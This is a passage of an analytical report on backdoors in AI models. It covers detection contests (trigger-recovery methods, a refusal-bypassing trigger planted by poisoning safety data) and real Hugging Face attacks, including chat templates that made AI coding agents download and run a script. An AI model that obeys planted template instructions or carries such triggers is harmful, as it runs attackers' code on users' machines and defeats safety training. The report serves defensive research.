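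These results make it hard to count the backdoors in a language model by searching for triggers. Entrants could submit 20 triggers for each target, and a team might have found 20 that worked but none of the ten planted ones. A working prompt may not be evidence of an attack, since Maloyan and colleagues suspect that models without backdoors have similar weaknesses.

Real defenders would also have no list of target texts and no known triggers to start from. The contest doesn't show whether 1,000 triggers made the task harder, because the organisers did not test the same models with fewer.

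### One trigger per chat model

A 2024 contest used five chat models with one trigger each, all based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). The organisers trained each model to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a secret string, such as "ILoveAppleJuice". They poisoned 25% of the safety-training data to make the backdoors strong.

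For each of the five models, entrants had to find a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that made the model give harmful answers to as many questions as possible. They knew what kind of behaviour to look for but had no exact target text. A separate model rated the safety of each answer, and the organisers added up the five models' average ratings. A lower total meant a more successful attack. The total was 12.0 with no suffix and −37.7 with the planted strings. The best of the 12 entries reached −33.4 and the runner-up −29.7.

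The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, found one planted string exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. Both top entries compared the five models' token embeddings. The models all came from the same base, so most tokens had similar embeddings in each. The tokens in a model's trigger appeared unusually often in its poisoned training data, which moved their embeddings further than those of other tokens. The winning team used these differences to narrow 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for each of four models.

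Several triggers in one model would probably have enlarged this list, since each would add its own tokens. A list five times as long allows 3,125 times as many five-token strings. But more of those strings would work as triggers, and a defender who only wants to reject the model needs to find just one.

The better results in 2024 may not be due to the smaller number of triggers, because the contests also differed in other ways. The 2024 entrants could compare five closely related models, and the organisers had hinted that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. A suffix also had to work on many different questions, which rules out many accidental solutions. Even so, the winning team found a suffix for one model that shared no token with the planted string and produced more harmful answers than the planted string did.

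### Up to four triggers in TrojAI

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a long series of detection contests in 2020 under its TrojAI programme. The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams developed detectors on some of these models, and NIST then ran the detectors on others the teams had not seen.

Models in the first three TrojAI rounds had at most one trigger each. Round 4 was the first in which a model could have several at once, according to *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, December 2020). *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives four as the highest number used anywhere in the programme. The table shows three rounds in which models could have more than one trigger.

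| Round | Task | Most triggers per model | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Image classification | 2 | 0.905 |
| 6 | Classifying text by sentiment | 2 | 0.907 |
| 11 | Image classification | 4 | 0.924 |

(The figures for Round 4 come from an analysis of a two-trigger image round whose size and date match it.)

The averages include only detectors that passed a minimum standard, so they show what the better detectors could do. They give no evidence that a few extra triggers helped the attacker. In Round 11, detection accuracy varied by no more than two percentage points with the number of triggers. Reese and colleagues also found that the number of triggers had no effect in a round on models that pick out names in text. In Round 4, one of the two leading teams had more trouble with models with a single trigger, and its accuracy shifted by about eight points.

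Reese and colleagues write that four was "not a hard limit". They kept the number low because extra triggers could make a model misclassify more ordinary images, and detectors often flagged badly trained models as backdoored. They therefore chose the limit to keep the test fair rather than to estimate what attackers would do.

The image rounds also provide little evidence about the clean-majority assumption. In the multi-trigger models that Reese and colleagues describe, each trigger redirected one source class to one target label. Four such triggers infect at most four labels, so most labels stay clean in any model with nine or more classes. In a model with 15 classes, they would cover four of the 210 source-target pairs, or 1.9%.

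Detectors did worse in Round 11 on models with fewer than 15 classes, classifying 76% correctly, compared with 87% of models with more classes. Infected labels make up a larger share of a small label set, which would weaken an outlier test, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. The number of triggers had no clear effect, and several teams analysed the weights instead of comparing labels.

Round 6 could have been a harder test, because two triggers can infect both labels of a sentiment classifier. The detectors correctly classified 92% of the clean models and 85% of the backdoored ones, but the published breakdown doesn't separate models with one trigger from those with two.

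The teams did much worse with large language models. In an early round, the backdoors produced fixed texts, and the models had memorised their triggers so well that the triggers appeared in their output. After the word "mercury", for example, one model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. The organisers then trained models with backdoors that changed the content of their answers instead. One kind of backdoor made the model answer the question correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to it. In the October 2024 round, with models trained to follow instructions, every detector had an AUROC below 0.6, not far above chance.

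The change in output is a more likely reason for the low scores than the number of triggers, because newly written advertisements contain no fixed text for a scanner to find. However, the training method and the models also changed.

### What attackers have put on public repositories

Researchers planted the backdoors in the contests, so a defender would need examples of trained backdoors from actual attacks to learn how many a real attacker would plant. Most recent reports of "poisoned" models don't describe trained backdoors.

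In November 2026, security researchers at malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They found five malicious language models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The attackers had tampered with the chat template, a short script in the model file that formats each prompt.

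Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k and had a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer attached to the end of the file. From 26 November, the template made the model begin every reply with a command to unpack and run that program. The other three, from an account called timdedid, told AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

"What is" works much like a trigger, but the rule for responding to it is written in the template, not learned by the model. Anyone who opens the file can read the rule, and replacing the template removes it. Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the malicious files still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models.

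ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a second case that month, in which the security company JFrog found a supposed version of Llama whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys but no model weights. The program ran when a user loaded the model with permission to execute its code. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories linked to the campaign, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

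The table separates these attacks from the backdoored models that researchers have distributed.

| Models | Origin | Where the malicious behaviour is | Trained triggers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from Mir2k | Real attack | Chat template and attached program | 0 |
| Three from timdedid | Real attack | Chat template | 0 |
| Fake Llama | Real attack | Program code | 0 |
| 2024 chat-model contest | Research | Weights | 1 |
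| TrojAI | Research | Mostly weights | Up to 4 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | Research | Weights | 1,000 |

None of the real attacks in the table involved a trained backdoor, so they don't support the claim that attackers plant only a few backdoors. They are also weak evidence that attackers don't plant many.

One reason is that security scanners can search for suspicious code and templates much more easily than for a backdoor in the weights. Even a perfect detector would have to examine a great many models. If it checked 1,000 randomly chosen repositories and found nothing, up to 0.3% of all repositories could still contain a backdoor (at 95% confidence), or about 9,800 of the 3.27 million on Hugging Face. If the detector missed half of the backdoored models, the figure would be about 19,600.

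The known attacks were also the easiest to notice. Users soon notice a model that starts every reply with a system command, but a trained backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses its trigger. Even then, the victim may mistake a wrong label or a bad answer for an ordinary error.

Attackers may also prefer templates and code because they are easier to use. Editing a template takes no training or poisoned data. This preference could make trained backdoors rare, but we can't infer from it how many backdoors an attacker who does train a model would plant.

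Even a confirmed case might not show how many labels were infected. Investigators who discovered a backdoor because someone had used it would know about that trigger, but not about any the attacker hadn't used yet. They could search for the others, but the 2023 entrants failed to recover most of the planted triggers even when they knew every target text.
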